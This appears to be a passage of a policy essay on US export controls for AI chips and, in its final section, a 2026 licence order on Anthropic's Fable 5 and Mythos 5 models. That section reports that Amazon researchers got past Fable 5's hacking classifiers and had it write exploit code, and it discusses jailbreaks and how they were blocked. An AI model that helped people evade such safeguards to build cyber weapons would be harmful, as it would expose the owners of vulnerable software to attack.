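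The table is based on the assumptions that the rival's success is equally likely under both accounts and does not affect the framing account's 60 percent. If both hold, visiting the rival's chip factories could do more to settle the disagreement than another study of speeches.

The broader capability account is harder to refute, which is partly a weakness. Kennedy and Lim's argument implies that controls tighten as a challenger catches up, whereas under Ding and Dafoe's formula the case for controls weakens once the challenger has caught up. Both could be right if governments tighten controls while the gap is narrowing and relax them after it has closed. But testing that explanation requires evidence of when the gap closed other than the change in policy itself.

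Even the original ratio of 3 to 1 is fairly weak evidence. Fairfield and Charman measure such ratios in decibels, defined as ten times the base-10 logarithm, so a ratio of 3 is about 5 decibels. They suggest about 30 decibels, or 1,000 to 1, for decisive evidence. Passing that threshold would take seven independent pieces of evidence, each three times as likely under the framing account.

Fairfield and Charman concede that putting numbers on qualitative evidence involves "a substantial dose of arbitrariness". *Understanding Bayesianism* (Bennett, Charman and Fairfield 2021) defends the method against critics who have questioned whether it is worth the effort. The method's most practical use is probably to show where scholars disagree. Two scholars who reach different conclusions about the chip can see whether they disagree about the starting odds, the 60 percent or the rival's factories.

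The result also depends on which explanations the researcher includes. Fairfield and Charman say that anyone who thinks of a new explanation should start again with fresh odds. Suppose the researcher adds the domestic account and gives relaxation a 60 percent chance under it as well, because the chip's maker wants the sales. If the three accounts start out equally likely, the framing and domestic accounts both finish at 37.5 percent and the broader capability account at 25 percent. The relaxation does not distinguish between the framing and domestic accounts, so the researcher would need other evidence, such as records of what the chipmaker asked officials to do.

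## Do chip controls follow changes in the technology or changes in policy?

The United States has restricted China's access to computing power for decades, and it has relaxed its controls several times, as in the invented example. In some periods, US officials changed the limits because computers everywhere had become faster, while in others they changed the rules for a chip that had stayed the same.

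### Limits that rose with the technology

In January 1996 the Clinton administration set limits on computer exports to about 50 countries, including China and Russia. Exporters needed a licence to sell computers above 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) to civilian customers there, or above 2,000 MTOPS to military customers. Officials saw little point in controlling machines that buyers could easily get elsewhere, and Stanford University researchers had predicted that computers of about 7,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, objected in 1998 that the researchers lacked evidence that exports of such computers could not be controlled.

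Congress, by contrast, tightened the rules after news that an American company had sold computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. It required exporters to notify the government before selling these countries any computer above 2,000 MTOPS. The limits still kept rising. In 1999 Apple advertised a desktop computer that US export rules classed as a supercomputer, and by 2002 the limit for China was 190,000 MTOPS, about 27 times the civilian limit of 1996.

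This period supports the view that controls follow changes in the technology. Presidents of both parties raised the limits even as alarm about China grew. In 1999 a congressional committee accused China of stealing nuclear weapons secrets, and in 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a US spy plane. Computer makers also lobbied for looser rules, but their argument depended on the fact that ordinary computers kept overtaking the limits.

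The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced the MTOPS measure with weighted teraflops, or trillions of calculations a second adjusted for the type of processor. BIS was carrying out an agreement among the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls. The new measure counted only calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more, which scientists use to simulate the weather or a nuclear explosion. AI chips later gained most of their speed from calculations on shorter numbers. Nvidia's A100 chip, for example, is at least 16 times faster on 16-bit numbers than on 64-bit ones. By 2022, the measure badly understated what such chips could do, which gave BIS a technical reason to write a new one.

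The China Rule of 2007 focused more on who would use a product than on the product itself. It required licences for about 20 categories of otherwise unrestricted goods if the exporter knew that the Chinese military would use them. It also let approved Chinese civilian companies buy some controlled goods without a separate licence each time. No advance in computing explains the rule's timing, so it fits Kot's argument about distinguishing civilian from military users better than it fits an argument about performance.

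### From named customers to a whole country

The official reason for Huawei's listing in May 2019 was the company's conduct, since US prosecutors had charged it with evading sanctions on Iran. Huawei was also the leading supplier of equipment for 5G mobile networks, which worried US officials who feared Chinese spying. This listing, too, was not about the power of any particular product. A week later, President Trump called the company very dangerous but said it might become part of a trade deal.

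BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, a rule issued on October 7, 2022, refers to 28 Chinese organizations that BIS had listed by name between 2015 and 2021 over supercomputing and related military work, including four whose machines it believed China was using for nuclear weapons research. With this rule, BIS stopped relying on names and adopted a presumption that it would refuse most licences to send advanced AI chips to anyone in China.

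Besides weapons design, BIS cited China's use of advanced computing for military planning, electronic warfare and surveillance of its citizens. It also cited China's announced goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and its military-civil fusion, which made it harder to tell what a product was for. BIS considered the matter urgent enough to issue the rule without first asking for public comments.

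The technology had not changed suddenly before the rule. The A100 had been on sale since 2020, and China had announced its goal for 2030 in 2017. ChatGPT, which made most people aware of what large AI models could do, came out almost two months after the rule.

The size of the lead US officials wanted changed more clearly. On September 16, 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. He argued that this was no longer enough for technologies such as advanced chips, in which the country should keep "as large of a lead as possible". Officials who want to stay two generations ahead can allow sales of a chip once two better ones have replaced it. But if they want the largest possible lead, they can leave the limit where it is while American chips improve, so that China falls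 further behind every year.

On August 26, three weeks before Sullivan's speech, BIS sent Nvidia an is-informed letter restricting sales to China of the A100 and its successor, the H100. The speech is therefore weak evidence for the framing account, since it came too late to have persuaded officials to impose that restriction. They had evidently settled on it in private, and internal records might show whether an argument like Sullivan's had persuaded them.

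The letter also covered any future Nvidia chip roughly as powerful as the A100. So officials picked the products first and published a general threshold six weeks later. The threshold was not arbitrary, since the A100 was one of the best chips available for training AI models, but it did not come from a study of how much computing power is dangerous.

### How redesigned chips led to the 2023 rule

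The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on an early version of the performance measure and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The A100 scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which did arithmetic as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. It then made the H800, a similar version of the H100. Neither needed a licence, although the H800 scored more than three times the performance limit. DeepSeek later used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, released in December 2024.

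In October 2023 BIS dropped the limit on data exchange, so slowing a chip's connections no longer helped it avoid the controls. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that chips below the old limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". This is a good argument about capability, but the A800 and H800, the chips with slowed connections, existed only because of the 2022 rule. A researcher who checked only whether new chips came before new controls would count the 2023 rule as a response to technology, when it was also a response to an earlier policy.

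BIS also rewrote the performance measure, because companies had complained that they could calculate the old one in several ways. The new formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that a chip can perform per second. The formula doubles this number because engineers count the multiplication and the addition as two operations. Chipmakers' published speeds usually include this doubling already, so multiplying the published speed by the bit length gives the same score. Exporters must ignore the higher speeds that some chips reach by skipping zeros.

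A second measure takes account of size:

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the processor in square millimetres

The rule has two tiers. A data-centre chip is in the upper tier if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. BIS's default was to refuse licences to send these chips to China. A chip is in the lower tier if its TPP is from 2,400 to just under 4,800 and its density is from 1.6 to just under 5.92, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is from 3.2 to just under 5.92. Exporters could send these chips after notifying BIS if officials did not object within 25 days.

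The scores below use Nvidia's published speeds for 16-bit numbers.

| Chip | Trillion operations a second | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density | Result under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Upper tier |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Below both tiers |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | Upper tier |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule, and it scores only 32 points below the lower tier. Its processor is the same size as the H100's but has much of its computing capacity disabled, which also keeps its density low. The H200 has the full processor and more and faster memory than the H100, but the two score the same because the formula does not count memory.

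The density test prevents a different workaround. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes the 2023 changes as a response to companies using many small chips in place of one restricted chip. If a manufacturer divided an A100 into three equal chips, each would score 1,664 TPP, well below 4,800, but its density would still be 6.0, so it would stay in the upper tier. Divided into four, each chip would score 1,248 and fall outside both tiers, but buyers would have to connect four times as many chips, which is slower and more expensive.

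The test depends on a chip's intended market as well as its technical performance. BIS exempted chips below 4,800 TPP that companies neither designed nor marketed for data centres, mainly to avoid restricting gaming chips. Two chips with the same score can therefore face different rules because their makers sell them to different customers.

### A worldwide rule that BIS never enforced

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule to control the spread of the most advanced AI models and large groups of chips worldwide, well beyond China. About 18 close allies could have bought chips almost freely, while most other countries would have faced limits on how many they could import. The technical argument for the rule was that Chinese companies could obtain chips through other countries or use data centres there.

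BIS announced the rule's withdrawal that May, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with countries in the second tier. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also mentions protests from industry and US partners.

The reversal had no obvious technical reason. The most striking AI event of those four months, DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January, led many people in Washington to call for tighter controls. But a new president, Donald Trump, had taken office and wanted to sell more chips abroad. He arrived in Saudi Arabia on the day the reversal was announced, and Nvidia announced a large sale to a Saudi state-backed company there.

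A supporter of the capability account could reply that the new administration had a different plan for staying ahead of China: making other countries depend on American chips before Huawei could supply them. BIS warned companies the same day that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate US export rules, which gives this argument some support. But the rivalry with China was much the same in January as in May, so although the argument explains why the new policy made sense to the new administration, we still need the change of government to explain its timing.

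### The H20: restricted in April, permitted in July

For about a year the H20 was Nvidia's main AI chip for China, and it needed no licence. On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export the H20 to China. The government said it was concerned that buyers might use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or pass them on to one. Nvidia said it expected to lose $5.5 billion on unsold stock and purchase commitments.

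Changes in AI models made the H20 more useful, even though the chip and its TPP of 2,368 stayed the same. In late 2024 and early 2025, developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models do much more of their computing after training, when people use them, and their speed then depends heavily on how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory. The H20 moves about 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with about 3,350 for the H100. This made it valuable for running the best models, although it was poor for training them.

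The April restriction fits the capability account fairly well. It fits the framing account poorly, because BIS acted by letter and no senior official had first made a public case against the H20. But the capability account doesn't easily explain the timing. BIS showed that it understood the importance of memory in December 2024, when it restricted sales to China of the fast memory that AI chips use, yet it left the H20, which came with 96 gigabytes of that memory, unrestricted for another four months. It restricted the H20 in the same week that the United States and China were raising tariffs on each other almost daily.

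Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the administration reversed its ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China after three months and assured the company that it could resume shipments. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales to China. Trump said he had asked Nvidia for 20 percent and called the H20 obsolete. The arrangement was legally doubtful, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law forbids charging a fee for a licence application.

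Officials gave two main explanations. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the United States should sell China enough chips for its developers to become dependent on American technology, but withhold the best ones. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said the restriction had been leverage in trade talks, in which the United States wanted China to resume rare earth exports. Bessent's explanation is more informative, because officials have little reason to invent such an awkward admission.

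### The H200: from near-certain refusal to case-by-case review

The H200 is a much bigger test because its TPP is almost seven times that of the H20. On December 8, 2025, weeks after meeting Xi Jinping, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The legal publisher JD Supra reports that the US government was to receive a 25 percent fee in exchange.

The formal change came in January 2026. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review applications one by one instead of presuming that they will refuse them. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory moves less than 6,500 gigabytes of data a second. The exporter must also meet several conditions:

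- The chip was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, and exports to China will not delay American orders or use up factory capacity needed for them.
- Shipments to China and Macau do not exceed half of the number shipped to US customers.
- An independent American laboratory tests samples of the chips in the United States before export.
- The buyer screens its own customers to keep unauthorized users from reaching the chips remotely, and no chips go to military users.

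The new limits fit particular products, as the 2022 limits did. The MI325X, the best chip AMD could sell under them, has a TPP of about 20,900. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, has a TPP of about 36,000 and still faces the presumption of denial. The H200 was among the best chips in the world in 2024, but by January 2026 it was at least one generation behind.

The 25 percent payment took the form of a tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chip has to enter the United States before anyone can export it from there. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the government simultaneously raised tariffs on chips with the same performance limits. An H200 that goes straight from Taiwan to Shanghai still faces a presumption of denial. The stop for testing lets officials check what they are approving, but the chip is just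 as useful to the Chinese military on either route, and the route matters much more for collecting the tariff.

US approval of H200 sales to China did not quickly lead to deliveries. Three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* said that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to approve sales faster. Yet in July 2026 Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The main obstacle was that Beijing was limiting imports. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. The US government had reportedly licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but most of them had to stay outside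 mainland China.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending October 25. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them and had no plans to resume. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Kress gave no reason, and that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong. Three days later, Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) described a congressional committee's report that highlighted four Chinese companies, all on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

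At the start of December 2026, Nvidia could still apply to sell the H200 to China but was not shipping any. Washington had approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, even though Alibaba is on the Pentagon's list. The approval is legal, but it counts against any account that treats the US government as a single decision-maker with one view of how dangerous a company is.

The administration had also just tightened its rules on data centres. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives a technical reason for the November rule, which is that progress in cloud computing had made remote access easier. But Chinese companies had been renting chips abroad for years, and US officials had long known about this gap in their rules.

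Shortly before the chip export rule came out, Democrats had won both houses of Congress, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned amid allegations about his private life, one of which involved an alleged Chinese spy. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) quotes the *Wall Street Journal*, which called the rule a sign of how the Huang affair was influencing policy. BIS also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, so it was not simply a product of BIS's own routine work. The *Journal* described the rule as "long-awaited", which suggests that politics affected its timing more than its content.

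An allowance of 100,000 H200s is about 130 times the computing power at which the November rule applies. The two policies do not contradict each other, because sales to China and to data centres covered by the rule both need a licence, and officials can attach conditions to either. But the amount of computing power that worried BIS in a Malaysian data centre is a poor guide to how much it was willing to approve for sale to China.

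### Explaining a chip that did not change

Supporters of the framing account can point out that the H20 was the same chip in March, May and August 2025, while its legal status changed twice. The H200 also stayed the same when its license review was relaxed in January 2026. In their view, officials went from presenting these chips mainly as a contribution to Chinese military power to presenting them as a source of American strength. Trump said the H200 policy would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

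Officials still cited national security when they loosened the controls. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) says that the United States would allow the chip sales "to strengthen national security". BIS had given the same reason for refusing such sales since 2022. An appeal to national security therefore does not by itself predict whether a government will ban sales or allow them.

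It is also hard to find an audience whose consent mattered. Congress did not vote on either chip, and many of its members objected. The H200 decision seems closer to Wæver's early version of the theory, in which the elite's declaration is decisive. Trump announced the decision, and BIS wrote a matching rule five weeks later.

Supporters of the capability account have three replies. The first is that China's own chips had improved, so refusing to sell American ones achieved less. This argument fits the H20 reasonably well. In the spring of 2025, Huawei was preparing to ship large numbers of its Ascend 910C chip, which by common estimates scores around 12,000 TPP, about five times as much as the H20. The argument fits the H200 less well, because the H200 has a higher score than the 910C and much faster memory. Kessler also told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000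 AI chips that year. Washington approved nearly 900,000 chips in six months of 2026, which would be a large addition to China's supply even if Chinese output had grown several times over by then.

Another reply is that sales keep China dependent. Kessler said that selling the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", and Chinese developers who write software for Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch. But sales can only keep China dependent if it buys the chips. On the day that BIS announced the new policy, Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had said China was rejecting the H200. The administration went ahead anyway, perhaps hoping that Chinese companies would persuade Beijing to relent. Given $2.4 billion of sales in one quarter, that hope was probably not foolish, but the 600,000 chips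 in Hong Kong suggest that it was too optimistic.

The strongest argument that the controls follow technology is that the H200 was no longer one of America's best chips. Officials reasoned the same way in the 1990s, when they raised the limits as faster computers appeared. The limit for sales to China rose from 4,800 to 21,000 TPP between October 2023 and January 2026, roughly in step with Nvidia's progress over a generation or two. Kessler made a similar argument in January, saying that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology".

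Sullivan knew in 2022 that the best chips of the day would soon be ordinary, and still concluded that the limits should not rise as chips improved. Officials can use the technology to estimate how far ahead a given limit will keep the United States, but they have to decide as a matter of policy how far ahead it should be. The Biden and Trump administrations decided differently, and that explains more of the shift from blocking H200 sales to allowing them than any change in the chip does.

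None of this explains the payments. A 25 percent tariff serves no security purpose, because it does not make a dangerous chip safer and a safe chip does not need it. On $2.4 billion of sales, the charge would come to about $600 million. The domestic account explains the payments much better. AsiaOne reports that Huang lobbied for months before the decision, which also supports that account. The lobbying shows that Nvidia wanted the change and had access to the president, but Trump might have agreed without it, since he was also trying to improve relations with Xi.

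Some members of Congress have tried to take the choice away from the administration. The SAFE Chips Act, which senators from both parties introduced in December 2025, would put Sullivan's policy into law for 30 months by making the Commerce Department refuse licences for chips more powerful than those China could already buy. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which Representative Brian Mast introduced the same month, would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips, much as it can with weapons. The Chip Security Act, from May 2025, would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location.

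These bills could help test the capability account. If a future Congress froze the limit and it stayed frozen while Chinese factories caught up, that would count against the account, because the restriction would outlast its usefulness. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will expire, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them.

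## Can a model's abilities alone make it a security matter?

The US government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, three days after their release, whereas Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips had been on the market for about a year or more when US officials changed the rules for them. Anthropic and the government agreed that the model underlying Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. If a security designation can rest on ability alone, this case is a likely example.

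### Eighteen days in June

The worry began with an earlier model, Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but kept from the public because of its hacking abilities. That month Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, the outgoing head of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting to warn them about the model, according to an Associated Press story carried by AM 590 The Answer. President Trump was due to sign an executive order on advanced AI on May 21 but called off the ceremony. *Trump explains why he postponed signing AI executive order* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026) reports that he worried the order could make the United States lose its edge. He signed a milder order on June 2.

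Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organizations for defensive work.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to "any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). That included Anthropic's own employees who were neither US citizens nor permanent residents. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had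 no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Talks followed almost daily. On June 26, Lutnick let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

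### A licence for something that never leaves the building

The Commerce Department did not publish the letter, so lawyers at first had to guess at its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls" Directive* suggested that the letter might have relied on a power to control exports that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. The letter's text, which Bloomberg published on June 16, cited different powers.

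The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal bases for the department's export controls on AI models. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department had never used this section before, according to an export control expert cited in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The other is a regulation that lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) send an is-informed letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia.

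Neither power fits the order well. The regulation concerns particular countries, but Lutnick's letter covered Canadians and Britons too. Both powers also require an export, but a Fable customer receives only the model's answers, not the model. BIS had long advised that such remote use was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought BIS lacked it.

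The government could reply that access to a model amounts to possessing it, because a foreign laboratory can put a huge number of questions to the model and train its own on the answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. BIS does not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program as an export, even though a patient engineer can work back from it towards the source code. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein offers the government a better theory in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). A model's answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a hacking tool. But the letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

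This legal strain counts against the administrative routine explanation, under which officials should restrict a model only if it fits their existing rules. Lutnick used a familiar instrument, since BIS had sent similar letters to chip companies for years, but he had to stretch its legal basis considerably. BIS had no list entry for AI models because it had abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created one for model weights. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on June 23, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later.

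### What the bypass revealed

Lutnick's letter referred to military intelligence but did not say what foreign agencies might do with the models. David Sacks, who had by then left his post as Trump's AI adviser, gave the fullest version of the government's case. As Rozenshtein recounts it, Sacks said a company trusted by both sides had found a way around Fable's safeguards that allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when it refused.

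The company was Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Its researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. When Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Every model Anthropic tried could write the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

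Anthropic was testing its own product and had a strong incentive to play down the problem. Still, its results are specific, and anyone with Amazon's report could try to repeat them. The government has published nothing comparable. If Anthropic is right, a Chinese company already offered this particular ability, so the order could not have kept it from China, and its nationalization score in Ding and Dafoe's formula would be close to zero.

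Officials may have worried less about those few flaws than about what else people could do with the model if they bypassed its safeguards. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards kept the public from using those abilities. The company reported that thousands of hours of testing had turned up no "universal jailbreak", a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of hacking tasks. But it expected someone to find one eventually, and a cautious official could see that as a reason to act early.

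### The case for capability

The capability account explains the background well. Trump had taken office promising to free AI companies from regulation, and his administration had removed many of Biden's rules. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) argued in May that the new models had crossed a threshold that even an administration committed to leaving AI alone could not ignore. When a government acts against its declared preferences soon after a technology improves, the improvement is a plausible cause.

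The way the controls ended is also consistent with this. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests. It promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, faster warnings about misuse, and computing power for joint research. Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

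But the model's abilities were much the same on June 30 as on June 12. The safeguards and the company's promises had changed, so ability alone explains neither the start of the controls nor their end. The better explanation is that officials feared what the wrong people could do with the model, which is close to Kot's argument about distinguishability. That would explain why Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back before Fable 5. Officials could check 100 organizations but not hundreds of millions of public users.

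The treatment of GPT-5.5 is harder to explain on this account. Axios had described the model as matching the original Mythos, and in Anthropic's tests it found the same flaws as Fable, but the government took no action against it. Rozenshtein noted reports that officials had no plans to control other models with similar cyber abilities. According to Anthropic, government testers judged both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the old ones were that good, a worldwide recall over one narrow bypass looks excessive.

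The order is also hard to reconcile with the government's chip policy. Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy for Trump, pointed out that the administration wanted to sell advanced chips to China while keeping the best American models from Britain. He said he couldn't tell whether he was watching a legal campaign against Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

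### The case for politics

Anthropic was already in a fight with the administration. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its models after the company refused to let them be used for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the June order, writing that every day proved him right to have thrown Anthropic out of the Pentagon. The newsletter Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raised the suspicion that officials were not seriously frightened by the model and wanted to hurt a company they disliked.

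Several facts count against the idea that the government was pursuing a vendetta against Anthropic. The warning came from Amazon, which stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered, although Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* mentions warnings from other companies too. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. Officials looking for a pretext could have withheld that approval. In June, while both models were still offline, California Insider reported that Trump no longer saw Anthropic as a national security threat. The government also settled within three weeks, which it had little reason to do if it wanted to punish the company.

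The lack of interagency review is weak evidence of the officials' motives. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the State, Defense and Energy departments do not have to approve is-informed letters (S&P Global, 2026). Officials acting out of spite would want to avoid a review, but so would officials who thought hackers might exploit a bypass that weekend, and the lack of review is about as likely in either case.

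The speed of the reversal is also ambiguous. Engineers could have fixed a technical problem, or the government could have got what it wanted in a negotiation. Anthropic's promises of early access and testing went beyond what the government could demand under the June 2 executive order, which only invited companies to cooperate. Some of the promises built on existing work, and Anthropic may have offered them freely. But whatever the government intended, it ended up with more influence over the company than before.

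Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on June 18 with questions whose answers would help separate these readings. In the letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), they asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether the department had tested them all against the same standard, and whether it had asked Anthropic to fix the problem before ordering it to act. The last question matters because if Anthropic refused a reasonable request, as Sacks maintained, its conduct could explain why it alone received a letter. Reuters' source said the administration contacted the company on the Friday of the order. If that was the first contact, Anthropic had hours at most to respond.

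### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary framework

Two weeks later, the government's handling of another model provided a partial test. The June 2 order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), had told agencies to set up a voluntary framework for checking advanced models before release. Under the order, agencies develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

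The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorizes a mandatory licence for releasing AI models. Ten days later, Lutnick imposed a licence requirement on two models. This did not technically break the order, because he relied on export law rather than the framework. But companies could now see what might happen if they did not cooperate.

The framework was not yet ready when OpenAI prepared to release GPT-5.6. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. According to the risk analysis firm RANE (2026), OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default". The government cleared a broad release on July 8.

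| Model | Situation in June 2026 | US action | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Already public; found the flaws in Amazon's report | None | Unchanged |
| Fable 5 | Public, with strong safeguards and a reported bypass | Licence for any foreign person | Restricted for 18 days |
| Mythos 5 | Limited to vetted partners, with fewer safeguards | Licence for any foreign person | Eased after 14 days, free after 18 |
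| GPT-5.6 | About to be released | Request to limit the release | Unchanged |

Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, treated the GPT-5.6 case as settling whether officials had singled out Anthropic. The case does weaken the idea that they cared only about one company, because OpenAI was on much better terms with the administration and still had to wait. But OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received an order. GPT-5.6's legal position never changed, so it was never under a security designation. The abilities of the two companies' models may explain why officials stepped in both times, but not why they used the law only once.

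OpenAI had also seen what happened to its rival. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's voluntary path. The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is therefore voluntary in name only.

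Trump's allies disagreed about the new approach. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that Sacks, who had defended the action against Anthropic, warned after the request to OpenAI that the country would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". Perhaps Sacks saw the first case as an emergency and the second as the start of a policy. A less flattering explanation, from the domestic account, is that people find it easier to support restrictions on a company they have spent months attacking. Government agencies were also divided. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) describes companies negotiating with many agencies that were sometimes at odds with each other.

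### An order that nobody announced

In securitization theory, someone tells an audience that a threat justifies exceptional measures. But Lutnick wrote to one chief executive, and his department declined to comment. The public learned of the order that evening because Anthropic had to explain why its most powerful products had disappeared. If BIS had restricted a model with a few dozen foreign customers, the company could have dropped them quietly, and the order might never have become public.

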